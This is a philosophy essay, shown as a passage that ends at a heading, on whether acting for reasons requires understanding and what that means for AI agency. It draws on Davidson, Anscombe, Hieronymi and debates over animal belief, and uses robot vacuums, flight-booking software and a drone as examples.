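# Does Agency Require Understanding? Acting for Reasons, Primitive Agency and Artificial Systems

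## The question and the argument from reasons

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Someone who raises her hand to greet a friend does something. If a magnetic pulse to her brain makes her hand go up, or a doctor taps her knee and her leg kicks, the movement merely happens to her. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong uses pairs like these to introduce the question of whether machines can act. Philosophers call only the things we do *actions*, and they call a system that can perform actions an *agent*. Many hold that to act is to do something for a reason, and that only a being with some understanding can have reasons. If they are right, and if machines understand nothing, then no machine is an agent.

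Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left when we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. On the usual reading, the remainder is what is missing when a sleeper's arm goes up because somebody tickles him, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. The same entry also makes broader distinctions. A fire is active when it burns a log, and the log is passive, but ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle treats human deeds such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater as exercises of reason, which sets them apart from what animals do. So a machine could be active in the way a fire is and still perform no actions.

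A robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a table leg, backs off and turns. Later a child carries it to the kitchen. The turn looks like something the robot does, and the trip to the kitchen looks like something that happens to it. There is much the same contrast between a fire spreading up a curtain and being put out with a blanket, but hardly anyone counts fire as an agent.

Software built on a language model, a program trained to predict text, is a harder case because it can carry out errands that people otherwise do themselves, such as buying a plane ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the travel-technology firm Travelport, Mastercard and two partners announced in November 2026 that an AI travel agent had completed a live purchase, from searching for fares to issuing the ticket. The traveller checked the flight in a chat and approved the exact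 booking and price before payment. Her approval makes the purchase hers, as it would be if she had used a web form, but it leaves open whether the software did the searching or whether the searching only went on inside it.

The words people use will not settle this question. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced that ChatGPT "now thinks and acts", but people also say that detergent cleans stains and that volcanoes destroy villages. In computer science, "agent" is a technical term for anything that takes in input and produces output toward a task, so the vacuum cleaner and the booking software are both agents by definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents in roughly this sense, and Wong complains that the book does not defend the idea that such systems act. Some practical decisions also do not require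 an answer. United Airlines barred AI agents from booking flights for travellers because of security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026), and neither concern depends on whether the software performs actions.

### Is it an action, and is it an agent?

Wong separates two problems that philosophers usually treat as one. The problem of action is how to distinguish behaviour that exercises a system's agency from behaviour that merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Only agents perform actions, so anyone who sorts a system's behaviour into actions and things that merely happen to it has already assumed that it is an agent.

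The assumption is harmless with healthy adult humans. Nobody doubts that they act, so philosophers have gone straight to the sorting. But the assumption is in doubt for infants, animals remote from us and machines, and Wong concludes that agenthood has to come first. In his example, which is much like the vacuum cleaner, we can distinguish an output that a machine produces through learning from one caused by a glitch in its circuits, but this does not yet show that the machine is active in any substantial way when it produces the learned output.

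The priority is not absolute. To judge whether a system can act, one needs some idea of which parts of its ordinary behaviour would be actions if it could, as Wong also points out. For example, deciding whether booking software is an agent requires asking what it would be doing when it picks a flight. The priority does rule out declaring a machine an agent only because its behaviour divides neatly into active and passive.

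### Three senses of "reason"

"Reason", like "agent", is ambiguous. Constantine Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, describes missing a lecture because he overslept. His oversleeping is a reason *why* he missed it but not a reason *for which* he missed it, because it was not a consideration he acted on. If he keeps oversleeping and sees his doctor about it, his oversleeping is a reason for which he goes.

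There are also reasons that favour an act, whether or not anyone acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the reason for which she acts is not the one that favours the tax. Shakespeare's Othello shows that the reason for which someone acts can also differ from the reason that explains the act. He kills Desdemona for the reason that she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so no such fact favours the killing, and the fact that he *believes* she has been explains why he does it. Acting for a reason, then, is doing something in light of a consideration that favours it, or that the agent takes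 to favour it, where this explains why the agent does it.

Sandis grants that a robot's programming and surroundings can explain why it behaves as it does. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner stops at the top of a staircase. A sensor reading is the reason why it stopped, and the danger of a fall that would break the machine is a reason that favours stopping. But that danger may only be the reason for which its engineers fitted the sensor. The booking software seems closer to acting for a reason, because a low fare both favours choosing a flight and explains why the software chose it. Even so, a reason can both favour and explain a response without being the reason for which it was made. Dust in the nose explains a sneeze, and clearing out the dust is a good thing, yet nobody sneezes *for the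 reason that* there is dust in her nose. The sneezer does not take the dust as a point in favour of sneezing, and it is hard to say what would show that the software, unlike her, takes the low fare as a point in favour of its choice.

Philosophers have answered Sandis's question both ways. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) answers no for black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot readily follow. Explaining a decision by someone's reasons assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the paper argues that these models do not meet that condition. It holds that causal explanations suit them better, and that talk of their reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons.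 They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. But working well is not enough to show that a system acts for reasons, since sneezing also works well and is not done for reasons.

Whether agency requires understanding affects what people can ask of artificial systems. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of a system that labels a woman named Lucie high risk. She is entitled to a justification, and a list of what caused the output is not obviously a justification.

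### The argument from reasons

Four more terms need to be distinguished. *Intelligence* is skill at solving problems and reaching goals. *Understanding* is a grasp of what something means or why it matters. *Mindedness* is having mental states of any kind, such as perceptions, beliefs or desires, whether or not they are conscious. *Consciousness* is having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but understands very little, while a chess program is intelligent in a narrow way and, on most views, feels nothing.

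The case against machine agency then runs as follows.

1. An agent is a system that can perform actions.
2. Every action is something an agent does for a reason.
3. Only a being with understanding can act for a reason.
4. Artificial systems lack understanding.
5. Therefore no artificial system is an agent.

Line 1 is a definition. The dispute is over line 2, *the reasons premise*; line 3, *the understanding premise*; and line 4, *the machine premise*. If some machine were an agent, it could perform an action. It would perform that action for a reason and so would have understanding, which contradicts the machine premise. If that premise is only about systems that exist now, the conclusion doesn't apply to future machines. To exclude them too, the premise has to cover any machine that people could build.

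The reasons premise is influential largely because of Donald Davidson, who explained actions by a "primary reason", a favourable attitude paired with a belief. AI researchers use his standard for different purposes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses it to argue against AI agency, but appeals to mental states rather than understanding. It says that philosophers explain actions by beliefs, desires and the capacity to act for reasons, that AI agents "are not known to have mental states", and that this suggests they lack genuine agency. The evidence is too weak for this conclusion, because not knowing whether a system has mental states is a reason to suspend judgement. *Active Inference* (2026) takes Davidson's standard to require that an agent act rationally and from mental states that cause the action, and proposes a way to look for these features in AI systems.

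The derivation is valid only if "understanding" keeps the same meaning from line 3 to line 4, and the word has at least two meanings. A traveller may grasp what "non-refundable" means, and she may also grasp why it matters, by seeing that it counts against buying the ticket. The understanding premise is most plausible when it concerns why things matter, since that is close to what acting in the light of a consideration involves. But the usual support for the machine premise concerns meaning. John Searle's Chinese room, for instance, is a thought experiment meant to show that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding them. On these readings, the premises are that only a being that grasps why things matter can act for a reason, and that machines do not grasp what symbols mean. To conclude that machines cannot act for reasons, the argument needs a further premise,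 that whatever fails to grasp meanings also fails to grasp why anything matters.

The extra premise is somewhat plausible for a language model trained only on text. If the text means nothing to the model, it is hard to see how a fare could matter to it. But the premise looks doubtful as a general claim, because a fox has no words and may still turn back from a gap for the reason that it is too narrow.

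Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses the word in both ways. His numbered argument is for a different conclusion, that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, but it makes similar claims along the way. He writes that training a model to predict the next word gives it competence without "any grasp of meaning". Later he considers a model that generates several candidate explanations and settles on the most frequent, and denies that it understands them "as competing reasons". He supports the claim about meaning with Searle's argument about symbols, and the claim about reasons with the fact that such models select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. A reader could accept the first claim and remain unpersuaded of the second.

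Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three disputed premises, and which one they reject determines what kind of agent a machine could be.

If we reject the machine premise, machines could be agents on the same terms as people, without any change to the theory of action. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to regard some AI systems as intentional agents. In some planning software, for example, the goal plays the role of a desire and the model of the environment plays the role of a belief. A defender of the argument from reasons can reply that a state may play the role of a belief in an explanation even if the system understands nothing. The two sides would then disagree about what understanding is.

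If the understanding premise is false, a machine could act for reasons without understanding them. Rejecting the premise has some support from outside AI, since some philosophers suggest that animals and young children act for reasons although they lack the concepts to think of what they do as good. *Against Coercion* (2026) also requires rather little of machines. It uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of weak reasons-responsiveness, which an agent has if, in at least some alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. On this account, current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. Booking software that would drop a flight if the fare doubled might seem to meet the condition too, but whether it does depends on what "recognise" means. If the output only has to change when the facts do, even a thermostat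 meets the condition, but if the software has to see that the higher fare counts against the purchase, the account requires understanding after all.

Rejecting the reasons premise would have the most far-reaching consequences, because a machine could then be an agent without reasons or understanding. A few odd cases are not enough to show that this is possible. If people sometimes act for no reason, perhaps when they drum their fingers, then line 2 is false as it stands. But its defender can still make the weaker claim that every *agent* is able to act for reasons, even if not every action is done for one. Combined with the understanding premise and the machine premise, this weaker claim still implies that machines are not agents. Refuting it requires an example of an agent that cannot act for reasons.

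Wong reports the objection from reasons and understanding, and says that *primitive agency* makes replies to it possible. He takes the idea of primitive agency from Tyler Burge, who counts even some single-celled organisms as agents, and notes that primitive actions do not necessarily require reason or a mind. He does not claim that any of these replies succeeds, or that any machine performs primitive actions.

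## Davidson's account of acting for a reason

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson defended an older view that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, held instead that giving someone's reason makes sense of her action without saying what caused it. Davidson's account, together with what he wrote about agency in 1971, implies the reasons premise, that every action is something an agent does for a reason.

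### The primary reason

A woman flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light. She has a favourable attitude towards turning on the light, and she believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls this pair of attitude and belief a *primary reason*. People usually mention only one of the two. A sailor who says she is easing the jib to stop the mainsail from backing need not add that she wants to prevent this.

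The favourable attitude, which Davidson calls a "pro attitude", can be almost anything that inclines a person towards an act, such as a desire, a moral principle, a social convention or a passing whim. It need not include the thought that the act is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who, even as he gives in, doesn't believe it would be worth it. The belief that accompanies the attitude doesn't have to be true. Someone may start a war in order to end all wars, and that is his reason even if the war won't end them.

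A primary reason shows the act in a favourable light. From the woman's attitude and belief we can construct a short argument: it is desirable to turn on the light, flipping the switch will turn it on, so there is something desirable about flipping the switch. She doesn't have to go through this argument. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson says it is enough that she has attitudes from which she could have reasoned to the act, had she been aware of them and had the time. The argument shows only that the act was desirable in some respect from her point of view, and Davidson calls this sense of justification "somewhat anaemic".

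Davidson later refined this view. If wanting something sweet meant holding that every act of eating something sweet is desirable, a person who also held that eating poison is undesirable would contradict herself over a poisoned sweet. So a want supports only the judgement that an act is desirable *in so far as* it has some feature. Someone who acts on the want has also made an "all-out" judgement that the feature was enough to act on, and in "Intending" Davidson identifies an intention to do something later with a judgement of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman objects that someone who finds two holiday destinations equally desirable can still intend to go to one of them, so intending seems to involve settling a matter that judgement leaves open.

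### Why reasons have to be causes

A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, a man might want to lose weight and believe that exercise would help, but exercise only because a friend asked him to. Davidson proposes that the difference is causal. When the man exercises because he wants to lose weight, that desire and his belief that exercise would help cause him to exercise.

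The point is clearer when someone has two reasons for the same action. Davidson imagines a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Each motive makes the poisoning look favourable to the poisoner, so that alone doesn't settle which one he acted on. He may be wrong about this himself, because if only one of the wants moved him, there is a fact about which one it was.

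Christian Kietzmann calls this Davidson's "master argument" and gives a stronger and a weaker version of its conclusion, that causation is the only way, or the best way, to distinguish the reason someone acted on from one she merely had. Davidson's own wording in 1963 is closer to the weaker version. He argues that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", only a causal scheme promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. The argument therefore depends on there being no satisfactory alternative, and Kietzmann thinks there is a good one in the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright.

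Another alternative appeals to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. Defenders of this view say that such facts depend on the goals of her action, not on its causes. But the test fails when the agent has a second reason that would have moved her in the absence of the first. Mary might eat asparagus for her health and yet be so fond of the taste that she would have eaten it even if it had been unhealthy. She then fails the test for eating it for her health, though health was still her reason. A causal theorist can say that her concern for her health moved her to eat it.

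Davidson also had to answer arguments that reasons cannot be causes. A. I. Melden had argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, whereas wanting to signal a turn and signalling it are connected by meaning. Davidson replied that this connection is between our descriptions of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun is still a cause of sunburn.

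Other critics objected that causes imply laws, and that there is no law that people who want light flip switches. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that one is needed. If Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, the event reported on page 5 caused the one reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law linking events reported on those pages. The law that covers the case describes the events in other terms. The laws behind human action may likewise be neurological, chemical or physical. So a complete electrical explanation of what a computer does would not show that the computer has no reasons, any more than a complete neurological explanation of what a person does would show that the person has none.

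### One event under several descriptions

When the woman flips the switch, she turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, she also alerts a prowler that she is home. On Davidson's view, she has done one thing, which we have described in four ways.

Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Her wanting to turn on the light was her reason for flipping the switch, but she had no reason for alerting the prowler. Since flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event, Davidson ties reasons to actions under particular descriptions. An attitude and a belief are a primary reason for an action under a given description only if the attitude is in favour of actions with some property and the belief is that the action, under that description, has that property.

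In "Agency" (1971), Davidson uses the same idea to say which events are a person's actions. He concludes that an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If I spill my coffee on purpose, the spilling is my action. It is still my action if I think the cup holds tea and mean to empty it, because I spilled the coffee by intentionally emptying the cup. But if somebody jogs my hand, I do nothing intentionally, so the spilling is not my action. Similarly, if a naval officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action. It would not have been his action if a wave had thrown him against the firing button.

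The woman alerted the prowler by turning on the light, turned on the light by flipping the switch, and flipped the switch by moving her finger. Moving her finger was a *basic action*, meaning that she did not do it by doing something else. (Davidson's term is "primitive action", which is unrelated to Burge's primitive agency.) Davidson holds that contracting her muscles in this way just is moving her finger, so it does not count as something else by which she moved it.

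Davidson goes on to argue that basic actions are the only actions there are. "We never do more than move our bodies," he writes; "the rest is up to nature." Suppose a queen kills the king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, even though the poison has not yet killed him. Her killing the king is therefore the same action as her moving her hand, described by its result.

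Davidson uses "bodily movement" broadly, to include standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he sets these hard cases aside. Taken literally, the term would rule out booking software, which has no body to move. On the broader reading, sending an instruction to an airline's computer might be a basic action of the software, and buying the ticket would be the same event described by its result. Whether sending the instruction is an action would still depend on whether the software does it intentionally.

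Every action is intentional under some description, and if people do something intentionally, they do it for a reason. The reasons premise follows, that every action is something the agent does for a reason under some description. The words "under some description" are needed because alerting the prowler was an action, but the woman had no reason for it under that description.

People sometimes say they did something "for no reason", which seems to contradict the second step. Davidson takes them to mean that they had no *further* reason besides wanting to do it. He says this almost in passing and adds that his main argument does not depend on it, but the reasons premise does. This reading also makes the premise rather trivial. If calling an act intentional already guarantees that the agent wanted to do it, and the want counts as a reason, then no intentional act could be a counterexample.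 Critics have still looked for one among the things people and animals do without any apparent reason.

### The climber who lets go

The right attitude and belief can cause the movement they favour without the person acting. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call the route from his reasons to his movement a *deviant causal chain*.

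Davidson also discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the victim to death. This case is easier than the climber's. The man fired intentionally, and we can say he didn't kill intentionally because the death did not follow his plan. In the climber's case, the odd causal link is inside him and he performs no action at all.

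Davidson argues that for any state we add to the causal chain, we must again ask how it caused the next thing. For example, we could require the climber's want and belief to cause a further want, to loosen his grip, and require that want to cause the loosening. But the further want might also loosen his grip by unnerving him.

Later philosophers have tried other repairs, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia surveys, but they have not agreed on a solution. Harry Frankfurt required that something guide the movement while it happens, not merely set it off. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's movement fails this requirement, because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if he had noticed a safety latch on his hips.

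Davidson's answer was that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way". In 1963 he expected to be able to define the right way without circularity, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of doing so. "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) explains that the right way probably involves a process of reasoning that meets standards of rationality. We could not describe that process in terms of belief, desire and cause alone, because we would have to explain how a person reaches a decision when her evidence and her desires conflict, and that requires notions such as good evidence.

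Davidson had another reason for doubting that the conditions could be listed completely. A complete list would amount to a law that whenever someone has certain beliefs and desires, and these further conditions hold, she will act in a certain way. Davidson thought that no precise law of this kind exists. We work out what people believe and want by looking for a reasonably coherent pattern in everything they do, and physics has no counterpart to that demand for coherence. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this "defeatism" and thinks it contains a valuable insight.

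The same problem can arise in machines. Imagine a drone carrying a crate on a cable with its battery running low. Its planning program assigns a high value to shedding weight and predicts that opening the clamp would do so. Suppose these states are a desire and a belief. The calculation draws so much current that the clamp, which needs power to stay shut, falls open before the program has selected anything. The desire and belief favour dropping the crate and cause it to drop, but the drone, like the climber, does not let go on purpose.

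An engineer will say that the right way goes through a command. This rules out the power failure, since the drone's log shows that the program never issued one, but it doesn't rule out an earlier fault. Suppose the number that represents the value of shedding weight is too large for its place in memory. It overflows and corrupts the comparison between the options, so "open the clamp" ranks highest. The program then issues that command in the usual way, and it happens to be the one a sound comparison would have selected.

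To exclude this case, the engineer has to require that the program compare the options *properly*, weighing each consideration as it deserves given the program's goals and information. That is a standard of good reasoning, and Davidson expected such attempts to end up relying on one. She could appeal to the design specification instead, but that records what she wanted the program to do, and it is not obvious why meeting her standard would make the reasons the drone's own.

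Nobody can complete the formula for people either, and people do act for reasons, so none of this counts against machines in particular. But we cannot show that a machine acted for a reason just by showing that states resembling a belief and a desire caused its output. The sensitivity proposal at least suggests a test, though one we cannot run on the climber. An engineer can run the drone again over a crowded street and see whether the clamp stays shut.

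### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe had defined intentional actions, without mentioning causes, as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. It is the sense "in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Lilian O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). Anscombe's example is a man who is moving his arm up and down. He is doing this to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water supply, which is poisoned, and he is filling the supply to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and shows his purpose in doing what the narrower one described. Davidson adopted her idea that these are descriptions of a single action.

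The question does not apply if the person can truthfully say "I did not know I was doing that", as the woman could about the prowler, but it does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason". Anscombe differs here from Davidson, who would still attribute a want to the person. But she adds that intentional action would not exist if that were the only answer anybody ever gave. This is close to the weaker form of the reasons premise, on which an agent must be *able* to act for reasons but need not do so every time.

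Anscombe also holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. I have to look at the blackboard to learn what you are writing on it, but not to learn what I am writing. To show how unusual this knowledge is, she describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man buys, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did. Like the shopping list, an agent's knowledge of her action sets the standard the action has to meet. Anscombe calls this knowledge both "knowledge without observation" and "practical knowledge", which *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* treats as names for different aspects of the same thing.

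So on Anscombe's view, the agent's thought makes the action the kind of action it is. In Sarah K. Paul's terms, the thought is a formal cause of the action rather than an efficient cause, an earlier event that brings it about. This seems to solve the problem of the climber. If we ask him why he let go, he can say only that the thought unnerved him. Like "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", that answer gives a cause and not a reason. But Anscombe grants that the distinction between causes and reasons is not always sharp, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul has argued that accounts like Anscombe's face a parallel problem.

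Davidson thought that Anscombe's knowledge condition was too strong. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but he doubts that it is working. If it is working, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. The example is convincing against the claim that people know everything they do intentionally. But it is compatible with a weaker condition that Davidson accepts, which is that an agent must know what she is doing under *some* description. The man meets this condition because he knows that he is writing.

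Booking software can print an answer when a traveller asks why it chose a flight. If it gets that answer by reading its own activity log, it is in the detective's position rather than the shopper's. Researchers have had to test whether the reasons language models give for their answers have any better basis than this.

### Hieronymi's criticism

Pamela Hieronymi, in *Reasons for Action* (2011), traces Davidson's difficulty to the first sentence of his 1963 paper, where he asks how a reason is related to an action when it explains the action "by giving the agent's reason". This conflates the agent's own reason with the reason that explains the act, and the two differed in Othello's case. Hieronymi's example is Erin, who leaves a room because she wrongly thinks the meeting is over. Davidson's primary reason is the explaining kind, a pair of mental states, and the agent's own reason enters his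 account only as something those states are about.

Hieronymi thinks the climber case shows what Davidson's account leaves out. The climber believes that letting go would make him safer, which counts in favour of letting go, but he does not let go in light of that. His belief has the right content and it has an effect, but Davidson's conditions do not connect the two. If she is right, the case raises more than a question about the causal route to the action, because the conditions never mention the agent's taking anything as a reason.

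Hieronymi proposes instead that someone acts for a reason when she takes certain considerations to settle whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention. Erin takes the supposed end of the meeting to settle whether to leave, but the climber does not settle whether to let go. Hieronymi says that the connections here are "too tight for deviance", which is true, but they are tight because the account builds in what Davidson could not define. She largely concedes this, comparing her account to saying that Erin won a match because she scored more points than her opponent. That explanation is correct but uninformative, although any better one has to fit it.

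Hieronymi's criticism matters for the understanding premise, that only a being with understanding can act for a reason. Taking a consideration to settle whether to act sounds a lot like grasping why it matters. If acting for a reason requires this, the premise is much easier to defend than on Davidson's conditions alone. But Hieronymi leaves open that some arrangement of causes might amount to taking a consideration in this way, and nothing in her account requires the causes to be biological.

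### What a machine would need

On the causal account alone, a machine acts for a reason if it meets these conditions:

1. It has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind.
2. It believes that what it is doing is an action of that kind.
3. The attitude and the belief cause what it does.
4. They cause it in the right way.
5. It knows, under some description, what it is doing.

The first two conditions look undemanding because Davidson counts so much as a favourable attitude, but he also came to hold that only a creature with language can have beliefs. Nobody has defined the fourth condition. The fifth comes from "Agency", and Davidson's later work on intention would add an all-out judgement in favour of the act. The machine does not have to deliberate, and its beliefs and reasons do not have to be good ones.

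Davidson does not include consciousness among the conditions for acting for a reason. Melden had challenged causal theorists to find some feeling or experience that causes a driver to raise his arm to signal a turn. Davidson answered that at some moment the driver notices his turn coming up. He thought it an exaggeration to call this awareness an experience, or even a feeling, but said it had to be the reason why the driver raises his arm. On this account, a lack of feeling does not by itself disqualify a self-driving car that registers a turn and signals.

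The first condition could still require consciousness. In the same paper, Davidson says that one of the essential criteria for a desire is its expression in feelings, so a machine that never felt anything might not have desires. But he also counts economic prejudices and social conventions as favourable attitudes, and a driver can signal out of convention without feeling anything about it.

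## What Davidson thought a being must have in order to have reasons

Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, and he thought that only people have language. On his view, a dog that runs to the door when it hears its owner pick up the lead has no beliefs, and so has no primary reason for running. Yet the dog seems to want a walk and to believe that it is about to get one, and if the want and the belief cause the running in the right way, Davidson's causal account seems to imply that the dog runs for a reason. Given the reasons premise, his denial that the dog has a reason means that the running is not even an action. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, draws this consequence from Davidson's position and adds that the position may not be the common view.

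Davidson's view of belief would also support the extra premise that the argument from reasons needed, that a being cannot grasp why anything matters without understanding, in the sense of a grasp of meanings. If Davidson is right, the fox at the narrow gap is not the counterexample it seemed to be. The fox grasps no meanings and so has no beliefs, and without beliefs it cannot treat the narrowness of the gap as a reason against going through.

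### The dog at the wrong tree

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson (1975) discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. He returns to the story in "Rational Animals" (1982), where the dog chases a cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. Malcolm holds that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

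Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person who didn't know this could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. With the dog, it is hard to say what would make one description of its belief right and the other wrong. Even if the belief is just about that tree, however we describe it, Davidson thinks the dog must still pick the tree out somehow, and he doubts that the dog can think of it as a tree. That would require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but someone with no such beliefs would not be thinking about trees.

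Davidson's first premise is that beliefs come in networks, a view known as *holism*. Hopes, fears and intentions depend on the same network. For example, a dog would need the concept of a tree to hope that the cat was in the oak, just as it would to believe it.

The premise is convincing about the concept of a tree, but it doesn't show that the dog has no beliefs. Its belief may be about something simpler, such as a tall thing that cats escape up. We could learn a little about what the dog is tracking by laying the cat's scent at another trunk and watching where the dog goes. Davidson concedes that such considerations show only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

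He also has to deal with the fact that we successfully explain what dogs and even frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Daniel Dennett puts a lot of weight on this kind of success, but Davidson thinks it isn't enough. Suppose someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles watches one follow an aeroplane. Her best explanation may be that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes that it can do so by moving as it does. She would be justified but wrong. We don't make her mistake because we know that people with that desire and those beliefs built the missile to move this way.

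Unlike the missile, the dog was not built by anyone. Davidson admits that animals behave in a much wider range of ways than missiles, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do. The missile example therefore shows only that the usual evidence for an animal's beliefs is inconclusive. To show that animals have no beliefs, Davidson has to find something that belief requires and only language can supply.

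### The missing coin

Davidson proposes that a being must have the concept of belief in order to have reasons. He argues that a creature cannot have beliefs without this concept, and that it cannot have the concept without language.

The first step of Davidson's argument relies on surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I am surprised. A loud noise could startle me even if I had no beliefs, but to be surprised I have to notice that things are not as I believed. I then believe that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this. Since beliefs come in networks, every believer has such a stock. Every believer therefore has the concept of belief, and with it the idea that what is true does not depend on what she thinks.

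The doubtful part is the claim that every believer must be capable of surprise. Suppose a squirrel digs where it buried a nut, finds nothing and digs somewhere else. It seems to have changed its mind about where the nut is. To do that it needs one belief about the nut and then another, but no belief about its beliefs. Davidson himself says that surprise requires more than changing one's mind, and he gives no separate argument that a creature that can change its mind must also be capable of surprise. Malcolm's view seems more natural. He held that a dog can believe something without being aware that it believes it, and that only the awareness requires language.

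As for the second step, language is clearly enough for the concept of belief, because to disagree with someone, I have to see that we are talking about the same world and can't both be right about it. But Davidson needs language to be necessary for it, and he admits that he does not know how to show this. He says only that he has no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept of objective truth.

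Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that no single reading of "concept of belief" makes Davidson's argument sound. The concept could be the one psychologists test for when they ask whether a child can tell that somebody else has a false belief. Children under four generally fail such tests, according to Susan Hurley's *Making sense of animals*, yet three-year-olds talk and seem to believe many things, so on this reading the first step looks false. The concept could instead be only a sense that things may not be as they seem. Perhaps every believer has that, but then it is unclear why it would require language.

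Davidson could reply that a three-year-old has part of the concept, since he came to regard thoughtfulness in a developing child as a matter of degree. But then some animals may have part of it too. Hurley describes experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees went for food more often when a dominant rival had not seen the experimenters hide or move it. A chimpanzee might do this by keeping track of what the rival has seen, without understanding that the rival is wrong about anything, so the experiments do not show that it has the concept of a false belief.

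### Two speakers and a table

Davidson's own account of what language contributes starts from a puzzle about causes. When a dog salivates at the ringing of a bell, why say that it is responding to the bell rather than to the vibrating air beside its ears or the firing of its nerves? The nearer causes seem to be better candidates, because the same vibration would make the dog salivate even without a bell.

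Davidson answers that we observers also respond to bells, and the bell is the common cause of our responses and the dog's. Similarly, a child who learns to say "table" is responding to tables rather than to patterns of light on her eyes, because the table is where a line from the child meets a line from her teacher. A third line, between child and teacher, completes the triangle, so Davidson calls this *triangulation*.

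Triangulation also makes error possible. Each of two creatures can learn to connect the other's reactions with things in the world. It then expects the thing when it sees the reaction, and sometimes the thing isn't there. Some monkeys do this. They give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and the others climb, run or hide depending on the call. Davidson denies that these monkeys have thoughts. He thinks they could judge that a call was mistaken only if they could tell one another what they take to be the case.

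According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson asks what constrains a radical interpreter, someone who has to work out a stranger's language from scratch, and from this reaches the claim that thinkers must communicate. One objection is that what an interpreter needs to find out what a creature is thinking about may not be what the creature needs to think about it. Davidson answers that without a second creature there would be nothing to find out, because nothing would make a dog's response a response to a bell rather than to the vibrating air.

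But other facts might fix what a dog is responding to. A dog can see, hear and nudge the same bell, and the bell is the common source of all three perceptions. The dog's ancestors also presumably benefited from hearing because it helped them detect prey and predators, not air. Neither fact gives the dog an idea of error. But if either fixes what the dog is responding to, the case for requiring language again depends on the claim that believers need the concept of belief, which Davidson did not establish.

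### Hurley's islands of reasons

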